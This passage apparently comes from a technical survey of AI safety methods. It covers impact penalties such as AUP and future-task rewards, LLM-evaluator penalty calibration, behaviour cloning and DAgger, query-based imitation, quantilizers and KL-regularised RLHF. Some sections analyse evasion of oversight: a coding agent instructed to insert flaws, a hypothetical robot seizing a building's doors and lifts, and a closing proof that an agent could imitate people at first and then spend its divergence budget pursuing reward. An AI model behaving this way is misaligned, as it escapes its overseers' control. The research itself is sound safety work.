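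The experiments also showed that, because of how the penalty is scaled, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task, however harmless. When an episode ends, every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero, so the penalty for finishing equals the scale and the agent's total for reaching its goal is 1 − λ, which is then negative.

### A larger and more chaotic world

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced harder tests and said that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many live neighbours it has. The agent moves around the grid and earns reward by creating grey cells in marked places or by removing red ones. Its reward ignores the green patterns, some of which are so fragile that the agent can disturb them just by coming close.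 The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds, so Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli could no longer give each state its own random reward. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward, then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

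| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Higher | 28% as many |
| Create grey cells, with sources of random new cells | 111% | 39% as many |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells about | Lower | 63% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

These reductions are real but uneven, and on the last task the penalty removed only a quarter of the damage. Under a cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from the starting state, the agent did less damage than under AUP on two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself, but it also earned less reward there. In the world with random new cells, the agent under that penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

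Turner and colleagues were surprised that in SafeLife one auxiliary goal worked well and four or eight worked worse, because in the small worlds more goals had meant fewer side effects. They suspected that abilities are so closely linked across goals that one goal can stand for many, but this doesn't explain why adding more would hurt. The extra reward on two tasks also surprised them, and they thought the penalty might be working as reward shaping. They mostly tested agents on the eight levels used for training, but when they supplied a new level for every episode, even the worst setting of AUP caused fewer side effects than no penalty. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving.

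### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

The argument for AUP was based on the need to correct a reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* argues more simply that lost options matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks the vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The paper therefore adds a reward for how well the agent could carry out an unknown next task. Each possible state of the world is the goal of one such task, and all the tasks are equally likely. A task is worth γⁿ if the agent could reach its goal in n steps, and nothing if the agent could never reach it.

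On its own, this reward would lead the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because some future task might need it. The method prevents this by imagining a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start, usually by doing nothing. Both agents head for the same goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. If the second agent needs n′ steps, then in a world without chance the task is worth

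γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

By default the customer eats the sushi, so the second agent can never reach a state in which the dish is still full. A task that requires a full dish is therefore worth zero whatever the real agent does, and the real agent gains nothing by taking the dish. The vase survives by default, so if the real agent breaks it, the agent loses the reward for every task that uses the vase.

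Unlike AUP, the same formula does not penalise an agent for becoming more capable than the baseline, but it gives no extra reward for it either. The delivery robot would therefore incur no penalty for seizing the doors and lifts unless doing so also made some state unreachable.

In the tests, the researchers set the weight on future tasks as high as they could while the agent still completed its current one. Unlike the tuning in the earlier experiments on relative reachability, this needs no hidden safety score. The hardest worlds were two box-pushing puzzles with coins to collect, in which the quickest route leaves boxes stuck. Agents without a penalty left two boxes stuck in the first puzzle and three in the second. Agents rewarded for being able to return to the starting state did the same, because collected coins vanish, which makes that return impossible whatever happens to the boxes.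 Calculating the future-task reward exactly left no boxes stuck in the first puzzle but ran out of memory in the second. A neural-network approximation left an average of 0.53 boxes stuck in the first and 1.04 in the second.

### Scores from several evaluators

AUP needs a Q-value for every auxiliary goal, and somebody has to choose λ in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, remove both requirements. They replace the Q-values with scores from several evaluators, which can be smaller language models or simple automatic checks. Each evaluator i gives a score qᵢ(s, a) to every action the agent proposes, including a cautious default action a₀, such as doing nothing. The agent has its own score U for each action and takes the one with the highest value of

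U(s, a) − λₜ · Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the penalty weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If both are 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so nine harmless steps cancel the increase.

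This rule leads to a guarantee. Let λ̄ be a weight so high that the agent always takes the default action, which Overman and Bayati assume causes no loss. Once λ passes λ̄, losses stop and λ falls again, so it can never rise above λ̄ + η. Since every loss in excess of the target pushes λ upwards, the total excess must be limited too. After steps 0 to t,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

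The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets, but it takes many steps to become useful. With λ̄ = 1, λ starting at 0, and α and η both 0.1, the bound is 21% after 100 steps and about 11% after 1,000. The proof also requires that the evaluators' scores distinguish every other action from the default and that the loss be observable. Overman and Bayati extend the result to losses that arrive late or with random error.

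They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the player, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the player's options on criteria such as harm and honesty. The default was the option with the fewest violations. The results below come from one game, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting.

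| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 10% target the method halved the violations, and the reward fell by 5 points, which is less than the spread between runs. The violation rate was also much closer to the target than the proof requires after so few steps. But in this test, separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations in every option, and these counts determined both the default action and the loss. A real deployment may lack such reliable counts, and a designer who had them could simply forbid the worst options.

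In a second test, on software repairs, a coding agent had instructions to insert flaws. A panel of weaker models kept its rate of flawed work close to the chosen rate, but the agent solved fewer problems than it did unrestrained.

The formula keeps only the form of AUP's penalty. The scores describe the action, and the formula does not measure what the agent could achieve afterwards. Because it still uses absolute differences, an action that an evaluator rates as more honest than the default adds as much to the penalty as one rated less honest by the same amount. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that limiting a long-run average is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

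### Low impact, or only less harm?

People disagree about whether to penalise all changes or only losses because they disagree about what an impact penalty is for. On one view, it should keep the agent's influence small in general, in case the task reward is wrong in ways nobody has noticed. An agent with the wrong goal is more dangerous the more power it has, even if it hasn't yet broken anything. An agent with little influence could still be useful, for example by answering technical questions that help people build a better one, without improving itself much or gathering resources.

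The opposing view is that low impact is the wrong aim, because people want advanced AI for its large benefits. A cure for a disease changes what many people can do, so a penalty on all change would penalise the cure. Even with a perfect measure of impact, somebody would eventually set the permitted level too high in order to get more done. On this view, the penalty should cover only the options an agent destroys, as it does in relative reachability and the future-task method, and designers should look for other ways to keep an agent from resisting shutdown.

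A penalty on losses alone leaves some other safeguard to prevent the seizure of the lifts, and that safeguard has to work against a very capable agent. Penalising only *harmful* changes would, as Arbital's essay points out, again require detailed knowledge of human values. A penalty on all change needs less of that knowledge but prevents more useful work. Turner himself, in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, lists competitive pressure, which encourages developers to skip any safety measure that adds cost. He also doubts that a solution would do much to help people give an AI the right values.

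*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training networks to care for others, observes that both AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. This often protects people's options too, since neither the agent nor a person can put flowers in a broken vase. But if a robot locks a worker in an office for the afternoon and keeps the key, the worker loses many options while the robot loses almost none, because it can open the door whenever a goal requires it.

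Turner's early post on AUP treated a reward function as a specification of the agent's goal. In a note since added at the top, he says he now considers this a serious misconception. In his view, reward during training acts more like a setting that determines how strongly each experience changes the network, and a network trained on a reward need not end up seeking it. This doesn't affect the gridworld planners, because they calculate the penalised reward and choose whatever maximises it. For a trained network, the formula describes what training reinforces, but it doesn't determine whether the network will avoid impact in situations it has never encountered.

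## The case for imitating people

A large enough reward can outweigh an impact penalty, but an imitator has no reward to maximise. Its designers judge it by how closely its choices match a human demonstrator's, not by what those choices achieve. A larger reward for taking control of a building's doors and lifts would not make an imitator more likely to do so.

Demonstrations can also convey things that designers would struggle to put into a reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of teaching a robot to grasp objects, which is simple to show but hard to specify. An office worker who walks round a vase may never have thought about why. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) points out that people may have an arbitrarily good reason for never doing a certain thing, and an imitator benefits from that reason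 without knowing it.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this to the worst case, human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would let everyone else die. A system that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, they conclude that it will probably do neither, and that anyone who claims otherwise needs a rigorous argument.

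On this view, greater capability makes an imitator safer. Cohen and Hutter argue that a reward-maximising agent clever enough to take over the world could work out what its makers wanted and still have no reason to act on it. But an imitator is trained only to learn what people would do, so a cleverer one should be better at telling a human plan from an inhuman one.

The argument is strongest where the imitator faces situations like those on record. History shows what people did with the power they had, but gives little evidence about what someone with far more power would do. Cohen and Hutter also reject several arguments that a dangerous planner could arise inside an imitator. Their conclusion covers only systems trained purely to imitate. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that today's leading language models start from such a system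 but then undergo reinforcement learning.

An AI that imitates people can be useful even if it is no wiser than they are, because it can take over routine decisions and be copied many times. The online post *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* describes a faithful simulation of a human researcher that would run faster as technology improved and could work on making other AI safe.

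### Behaviour cloning, step by step

To build an imitator by behaviour cloning, the designer first records people doing the task, noting each state and the action the person took there. The designer then chooses a set of possible policies, such as all the settings of a neural network, and a learning algorithm searches this set for the policy that best predicts the recorded actions. The imitator follows that policy.

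"Best predicts" needs a formula. One option is to count how often the policy's choice differs from the person's. Another is the *logarithmic loss*, which adds up

log( 1 / π(a | s) )

over all the records, where π(a | s) is the probability the policy π gives to the action a that the person took in state s. The loss is small if the policy considered that action likely and very large if the policy considered it almost impossible. Foster and colleagues note that language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

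Suppose the designer has 100 records of people facing the delivery robot's choice, and the people chose each plan as often as in the earlier example. The table gives the average loss, using natural logarithms, for three policies.

| Policy | Do nothing | Walk round | Go through | Seize the lifts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the records | 1% | 95% | 4% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Walks round too often | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.27 |
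| Seizes the lifts one time in ten | 0.9% | 85.5% | 3.6% | 10% | 0.33 |

Any probability the policy gives to seizing the lifts has to come from plans that people did choose, so it raises the loss. The calculation does not use that plan's reward of 10. If the loss counted mismatches instead of being logarithmic, it would favour a policy that always walks round the vase, since that policy is wrong only 5 times in 100. It would spare the vase but not reproduce the demonstrator's probabilities.

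### How small errors add up

A well-known fault of behaviour cloning is that the records cover only states the demonstrator reached, while the imitator's own actions can take it into others. Suppose the robot turns slightly too far and scrapes a door frame. If the records don't show anyone at that angle to the door, the robot has no example of how to recover, and its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

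Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the imitator chooses wrongly in a state the demonstrator would typically reach, let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

imitator's cost ≤ demonstrator's cost + T²ε

The square arises because errors have more time to happen in a longer task, and each one has more time to do damage. By step t, the chance that the imitator has made an error is at most tε. In the worst case, every step after the first error incurs the maximum loss of 1. Summing tε over all T steps gives about T²ε/2.

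If ε were one in a thousand and an imitator could not recover from errors, it would spend an average of 4.9 steps of a 100-step task off course. In a 200-step task the average would be 18.8, almost four times as many. If it recovered immediately from every error, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

### Correcting the imitator where it goes wrong

One remedy is to show the imitator what to do in the states it reaches on its own. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) does this with an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The trained policy then performs the task, and the demonstrator says what they would have done in each state it visits. The algorithm adds these answers to the earlier records, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats. At the end,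 the designer keeps the policy that does best in a test.

The robot that scraped the door frame would now have an example of how a person backs away from one. Ross and colleagues prove that

imitator's cost ≤ demonstrator's cost + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the states the imitator itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost is of order Tε.

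If some mistakes can't be repaired, as with irreversible side effects, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. For example, if the cost counts every step on which a vase lies broken, even a perfect demonstrator can't reduce it after the vase breaks. The imitator also has to make mistakes during training. This is harmless in the video games that Ross and colleagues used, *Super Tux Kart* and *Super Mario Bros.*, where DAgger did better than earlier methods, but a robot training in an office might break the vase before it learns to avoid doing so.

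DAgger also takes up a lot of the demonstrator's time. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says DAgger needs continual access to the demonstrator during training, which many projects can't arrange. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy's actions and the person's can make the system oscillate, making it hard for people to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and hands control back once the system is safe.

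### Why longer tasks may be less of a problem

For over a decade, the T² result was a standard reason to prefer interactive correction. Foster and colleagues showed that under certain conditions behaviour cloning does as well with recordings alone. They consider the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at any point in the whole run. Until the first departure, both have visited the same states, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. The imitator can therefore estimate it from the demonstrator's records, without visiting unfamiliar states.

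For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state, training with the logarithmic loss gives

shortfall in reward ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, N is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from, n is the number of recorded runs, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With a million policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 5%, the imitator loses at most 1.4% of R, however long the task is. If R grows in proportion to the length of the task, so does the loss, and the square has gone.

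The older theorem still holds, so an imitator with a fixed error rate ε can lose on the order of T²ε. But ε can fall as tasks get longer, because longer recordings contain more examples. This assumes that the imitator uses one set of learned parameters throughout the task. If it had to learn a separate rule for every step, the extra examples would not lower ε, and interactive correction could still have an advantage.

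Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, no method of interactive correction can do better in general than learning from recordings alone, but they give special cases where it helps. In one, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any error in it is easy to fix on the second step. An imitator that only has recordings must learn the complicated pattern, whereas one trained with DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn the fix.

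In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game *Beamrider*, the shortfall did not grow as the researchers lengthened the task from 50 steps to 500. It did grow when the imitator had to close a series of brackets in the right order, because longer series require a more complicated policy. The tests favoured imitation, since each imitator was a neural network of the same design as its demonstrator.

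The theory fits human demonstrators less well. They don't always do the same thing in the same situation. For such demonstrators, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, even with interactive correction. The proof also assumes that one of the N policies matches the demonstrator exactly. If the closest policy differs on a proportion ε of steps, an imitator trained by counting mismatches can again lose on the order of T²ε.

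Smoothly varying actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, can be worse still. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physically stable system. This does not always happen, since the simulated walker also had smoothly varying actions. As remedies, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes gathering demonstrations from a wider range of states and having the imitator commit to several actions at a time.

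### An imitator that asks when unsure

These results measure average performance over repeated attempts at a task. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda object that much of life offers only one attempt. They contrast a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only a single car. They also mention a sales representative who emails clients. No one can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation would anticipate everything that clients need.

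Their imitator therefore never finishes training. At each step it either acts or makes a query, which hands the decision to the demonstrator. It starts with a collection of demonstrator models, each of which is a complete guess at the probability of every action in every situation. Each model has a weight, which represents how plausible it is. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. It updates the weights from the demonstrator's past choices, multiplying each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what the demonstrator did. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The imitator's own choices don't count, because they are no evidence about the demonstrator.
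2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The threshold α is a small number that the designer chooses.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The imitator queries the demonstrator with the probability left over.

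Suppose the delivery robot has three models, A, B and C, and α is 0.01. Even C's weight of 5% is above the threshold, so the robot keeps all three.

| | Weight | Do nothing | Walk round | Go through | Seize the lifts | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 1% | 95% | 4% | 0% | |
| Model B | 35% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% | |
| Model C | 5% | 10% | 70% | 0% | 20% | |
| Imitator | | 1% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 29% |

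The robot walks round the vase without asking 70% of the time, does nothing 1% of the time and queries in the remaining 29%. Under an ordinary method that averaged the models by weight, the robot would have seized the lifts 1% of the time, because of model C alone. Here, the robot can't take an action without asking if even one kept model gives that action zero probability.

Suppose the robot queries and the demonstrator goes straight through the vase. Model C gave this no chance, so its weight drops to zero, leaving only A and B. If the same choice comes up again, their lowest probabilities for the four options are 1%, 90%, 4% and 0%. These add up to 95%, so the robot now queries only 5% of the time. It may also now break the vase without querying, because it has seen a person do so.

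With α at 0.1, the robot would have dropped model C at the start and queried 5% of the time from the first step. That saves the demonstrator's time if C is wrong, but the robot may have discarded the true model.

### Fewer queries and a closer match

Cohen and colleagues prove three results that depend on each other. Without the first, an imitator could match the demonstrator perfectly by querying at every step. Let θₜ be the probability of a query at step t, k the number of possible actions, and w the weight that the true model of the demonstrator has at the start. The first result is that

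expected value of Σₜ θₜ³ ≤ k · (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum is finite even though it runs over the imitator's whole life, which may be endless, so the query probability must shrink towards zero. But the imitator may never stop asking. For example, a query probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind and lead to about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

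The second result gives the probability that the imitator never drops the true model from those it keeps:

P(true model always kept) ≥ 1 − α/w

If the true model starts with a weight of 0.1 and α is 0.001, this probability is at least 99%. Reducing α tenfold reduces the risk of dropping the true model tenfold, but increases the bound on querying a thousandfold.

The third result is that the imitator comes to match the demonstrator. Let gₜ be the total difference, over all actions, between the probability that the imitator takes the action unasked and the probability that the demonstrator would take it. If α is less than w, then

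expected value of Σₜ gₜ³, given that the true model is always kept ≤ k · (24/w + 12) / (α³ · (1 − α/w))

This follows closely from the first result. As long as the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability for an action can't exceed the true one, so every difference is a shortfall, and the shortfalls add up to the query probability. In the table, if model A is the true one, the robot falls short by 25 percentage points on walking round and 4 on going through, which add up to its 29% chance of querying. So the imitator becomes more accurate as it asks less often. Cohen and colleagues also derive a limit on how likely bad events become when the imitator replaces the demonstrator.

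### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants for three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions about each restaurant: whether it should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. The clients like variety, so the employee says yes to each feature with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1, depending on the client. She goes by intuition and couldn't write these probabilities down. There are twelve probabilities, one for each client and feature, and each has three possible values, so the imitator has 531,441 models of her to choose from.

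At any step, there is a three in eight chance that some client needs a recommendation. A client quits for good once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations they have received more than 100 times better than their own preferences do. For example, a client who insists on a Michelin star quits after the first recommended restaurant without one.

The researchers ran the imitator 20 times for 32,768 steps each, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. It queried the employee about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. A run of this length requires about 12,300 recommendations, so the employee made roughly 4% of them.

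The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. For one set of answers, the models it kept gave probabilities between 11% and 44%, so it used 11%. With a threshold this low, even very unlikely models can cause a query.

The test shows that the imitator can learn without a restart and without losing a client, but so few queries could not have been predicted from the theory. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could query at every step of a 32,768-step run and stay within it. The second result is much more informative here, because it implies a chance of less than one in 100 million that the imitator ever drops the true model.

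### What the guarantees require

All of these results assume that the true demonstrator is among the models. The travel agency meets this assumption by design, but Cohen and colleagues accept that no model will match a real person exactly. The imitator queries only when its models disagree, so if they are all wrong in the same way, it will act on the error without querying. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that an imitator with a sufficiently close model would still be safe, but they have not proved it.

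The designer should also set α a few orders of magnitude smaller than w, but w depends on the designer's starting weights and on the true model, which the designer doesn't know. Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on how to estimate w. They suggest letting the demonstrator make all the decisions for an initial period, so that most of the wrong models lose their weight before the imitator starts to act. This works best if the wrong models' early predictions differ greatly from the true model's.

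The method as defined is intractable when its collection of models is broad enough to contain a good model of a person. Cohen and colleagues suggest using every computer program that predicts the demonstrator's actions within a time limit, with more weight on shorter programs. The time limit makes the calculation possible in principle, but the number of programs roughly doubles with each extra bit of length, and the imitator would have to track their weights at every step.

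Practical systems need a way to detect uncertainty that takes less computation. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which an imitator queries the demonstrator when the outputs of several trained networks differ, or when a separate predictor predicts a large error. Another team had the imitator keep asking until its predicted error fell well below the level that triggered the first query, so the demonstrator answered more questions in total but was interrupted less often. These methods worked in their tests, but all the tests used environments that restart, and the three theorems don't apply to these methods.

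## The case for optimising while staying close to human behaviour

A pure imitator can't improve on the people it copies, so it won't find a quicker safe route that none of them has thought of. Optimising while staying close to human behaviour keeps their restraint but lets the agent use its reward to choose among the things a person might do. The designer can cap how much more likely any action becomes than it is under the base policy, which imitates humans, or penalise the agent for departing from that policy.

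### Sampling from the best of what people do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design with a cap, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes it as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the procedure. The designer picks a fraction q, and the agent then does the following:

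1. It ranks all the actions by expected reward.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their probabilities under the base policy add up to q. If the last action doesn't fit, it keeps only the part that does.
3. It picks among the kept actions in proportion to the probability it kept for each.

For the delivery robot with q = 0.1, this gives:

| Plan | Reward | People | Kept | Quantilizer |
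|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the doors and lifts | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Go straight through the vase | 1.0 | 4% | 4% | 40% |
| Walk round the vase | 0.8 | 95% | 6% | 60% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The robot never seizes the lifts, although that plan has by far the highest reward. Its average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.88, but it breaks the vase ten times as often as people do. With q = 1 it would simply imitate people. As q shrinks towards zero, it settles on the highest-reward plan that people ever follow, which here means breaking the vase every time.

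The tenfold increase is also the worst that can happen. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps at most D(a) of each action and then divides by q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the reward doesn't count. The designer need not know what c is, only that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

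expected harm from the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm from people acting as usual. With q = 0.1, the method's expected harm is at most ten times that, and with q = 0.01, at most a hundred times. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The picker doesn't have to trust any particular apple, whereas someone who searched as hard as possible for the best-looking one might be choosing only among bad ones.

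Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee when the designer knows only that the harm is never negative and that it averages k under human behaviour. If a policy makes some action 20 times as likely as people do, its expected harm could be 20k, because all the harm might come from that action. Among policies that keep this ratio within a chosen limit, the quantilizer earns the most reward. A commenter on the online introduction *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying near a safe policy.

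Carey shows that the case for a quantilizer depends heavily on the assumption about harm. If the reward can badly underestimate how good an action is, but not overestimate it by much, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If the error can be large in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

### Where quantilizers run into trouble

The bound is a multiple of the harm the base policy does, so it is reassuring only if that harm is small. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted base policy is supposed to come from. One answer is to learn it from a record of human choices. But if the imitator predicted one particular person almost perfectly, it would give nearly all the probability to a single action, and the quantilizer would have almost nothing to select from.

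MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This may be because the bound's factor of 1/q can apply afresh to every choice. If a disaster takes five unusual choices, a robot that quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1 could be 100,000 times as likely as a person to make all five. The designer can treat the whole series as one action, but then has to know how likely people are to carry out each complete plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions, and shows that the calculation need not be fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

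A simple approximation is to draw several samples from an imitator and return the one with the highest reward. With n samples, no action becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the imitator. Ten samples would lead the delivery robot to break the vase 34% of the time. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a single sample from a model of a good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base policy. Drawing more samples makes both the danger and the benefit more likely.

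*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that weakening optimisation is worthwhile, because it would probably limit all of an agent's planning, useful or not, and significantly reduce its performance. The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead outcomes count in training. An agent whose training ignores distant outcomes has no incentive to develop elaborate long-term plans, and it can still perform well over short periods.

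Carey tested quantilizers on three games whose rewards differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, the car should reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated figure should move forward without falling but was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the player could raise the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by behaviour cloning from the highest-scoring fraction of human games, 380 in pinball and 3,835 in Hopper.

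In all three games, an agent that simply maximised its reward exploited the flaw and did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat an ordinary imitator in Hopper, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Pinball. It also applies to an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a few hundred games only approximates one.

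### A charge for departing from the base policy

The more common method uses the KL divergence. For a policy π and a base policy b, it is

KL(π ‖ b) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / b(a) )

With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in *nats*. A policy that always does something the base policy does one time in N has a divergence of ln N. Ten nats therefore correspond to always doing something the base policy does about one time in 22,000, and 20 nats to about one time in 485 million. If π ever does what b never does, the divergence is infinite. The divergence can be small, however, when π never does something b often does. If people go left half the time and the agent always goes right, it is only 0.69 nats.

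The agent then chooses the policy that maximises

expected reward − τ · KL(π ‖ b)

where τ sets the price of each nat. The best policy takes each action with probability

π*(a) = b(a) · exp( r(a)/τ ) / Z

where r(a) is the action's reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute b(a) = π*(a) · Z / exp(r(a)/τ) into the objective. The rewards cancel, leaving τ · ln Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*). The agent can't affect ln Z, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so it does best by following π*.

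*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes how developers use this objective in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a popular way of training chatbots. They start with a model that predicts text, fit a reward function to people's judgements of its answers, and train the model to score well while penalising it for diverging from the original model. The fitted reward is always somewhat wrong, but its errors are small on the kinds of answer it was fitted on, and the penalty should keep the model giving those kinds of answer.

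Suppose the imitator that serves as the delivery robot's base policy is very slightly wrong, and assigns a probability of one in a million to the plan to seize the doors and lifts.

| Plan | Imitator | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| Walk round the vase | 95% | 93.8% | 1% |
| Go straight through the vase | 4% | 4.8% | under 0.1% |
| Seize the doors and lifts | 0.0001% | 1% | 99% |

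The change between the last two columns is abrupt because a plan's probability depends exponentially on its reward. Always seizing the lifts diverges from the imitator by ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats. With a penalty of 1 per nat, the plan scores 10 − 13.8 = −3.8, much worse than walking round the vase. With a penalty of 0.5, it scores 3.1, which is much better. A fixed limit on divergence would not remove the problem, since a limit of 10 nats would let the robot seize the lifts about three times in four. If the imitator gave the plan a probability of exactly zero, the robot would never choose it, however small the penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the same faulty imitator would seize the lifts no more than once in 100,000 attempts, however large the reward.

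### Why a careful imitator can't rule out a takeover

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful learner should keep small chances like the one in a million, even with more training, and that an advanced agent will use them.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence that training makes small, KL(person ‖ imitator). A small value means the imitator rarely gives a low probability to what people do, but it does little to limit the probability of things they never do. In the robot example, the faulty imitator is only about a millionth of a nat from the person by this measure. Yet if the person would never seize the lifts, a robot that does so is only 13.8 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the person.

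To show that the gap persists however much data the imitator has, Cohen and colleagues study an idealised learner. It considers every computer program that might predict the demonstrator, and gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. This is a formal version of preferring simple explanations. Their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrator well. Write a second program that gives the same predictions until some event E happens, then searches for a policy that earns a high reward and follows it.
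2. The added instructions are short. If they take Δ bits, the second program starts with at least 2^−Δ of the first one's weight.
3. As long as E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so no past record can favour either of them.
4. When E happens for the first time, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^−Δ to everything the reward-seeking policy goes on to do. An agent that follows that policy is at most Δ bits away from the imitator.

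Their Theorem 1 makes this exact. For any reward level v below the best achievable, there is a policy that earns more than v and satisfies, in bits,

KL(policy ‖ imitator) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ)

K is the length of the shortest program that describes a given object, U is the goal the agent maximises, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The search needs the product v·ξ to determine when to stop. The constant d accounts for the search code.

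None of these terms depends on how long the agent acts. If they came to 100 bits (an invented figure), the agent could pursue its reward for the rest of its existence with a total divergence of 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. It could also imitate people faithfully at first and save its allowed divergence until something new happened.

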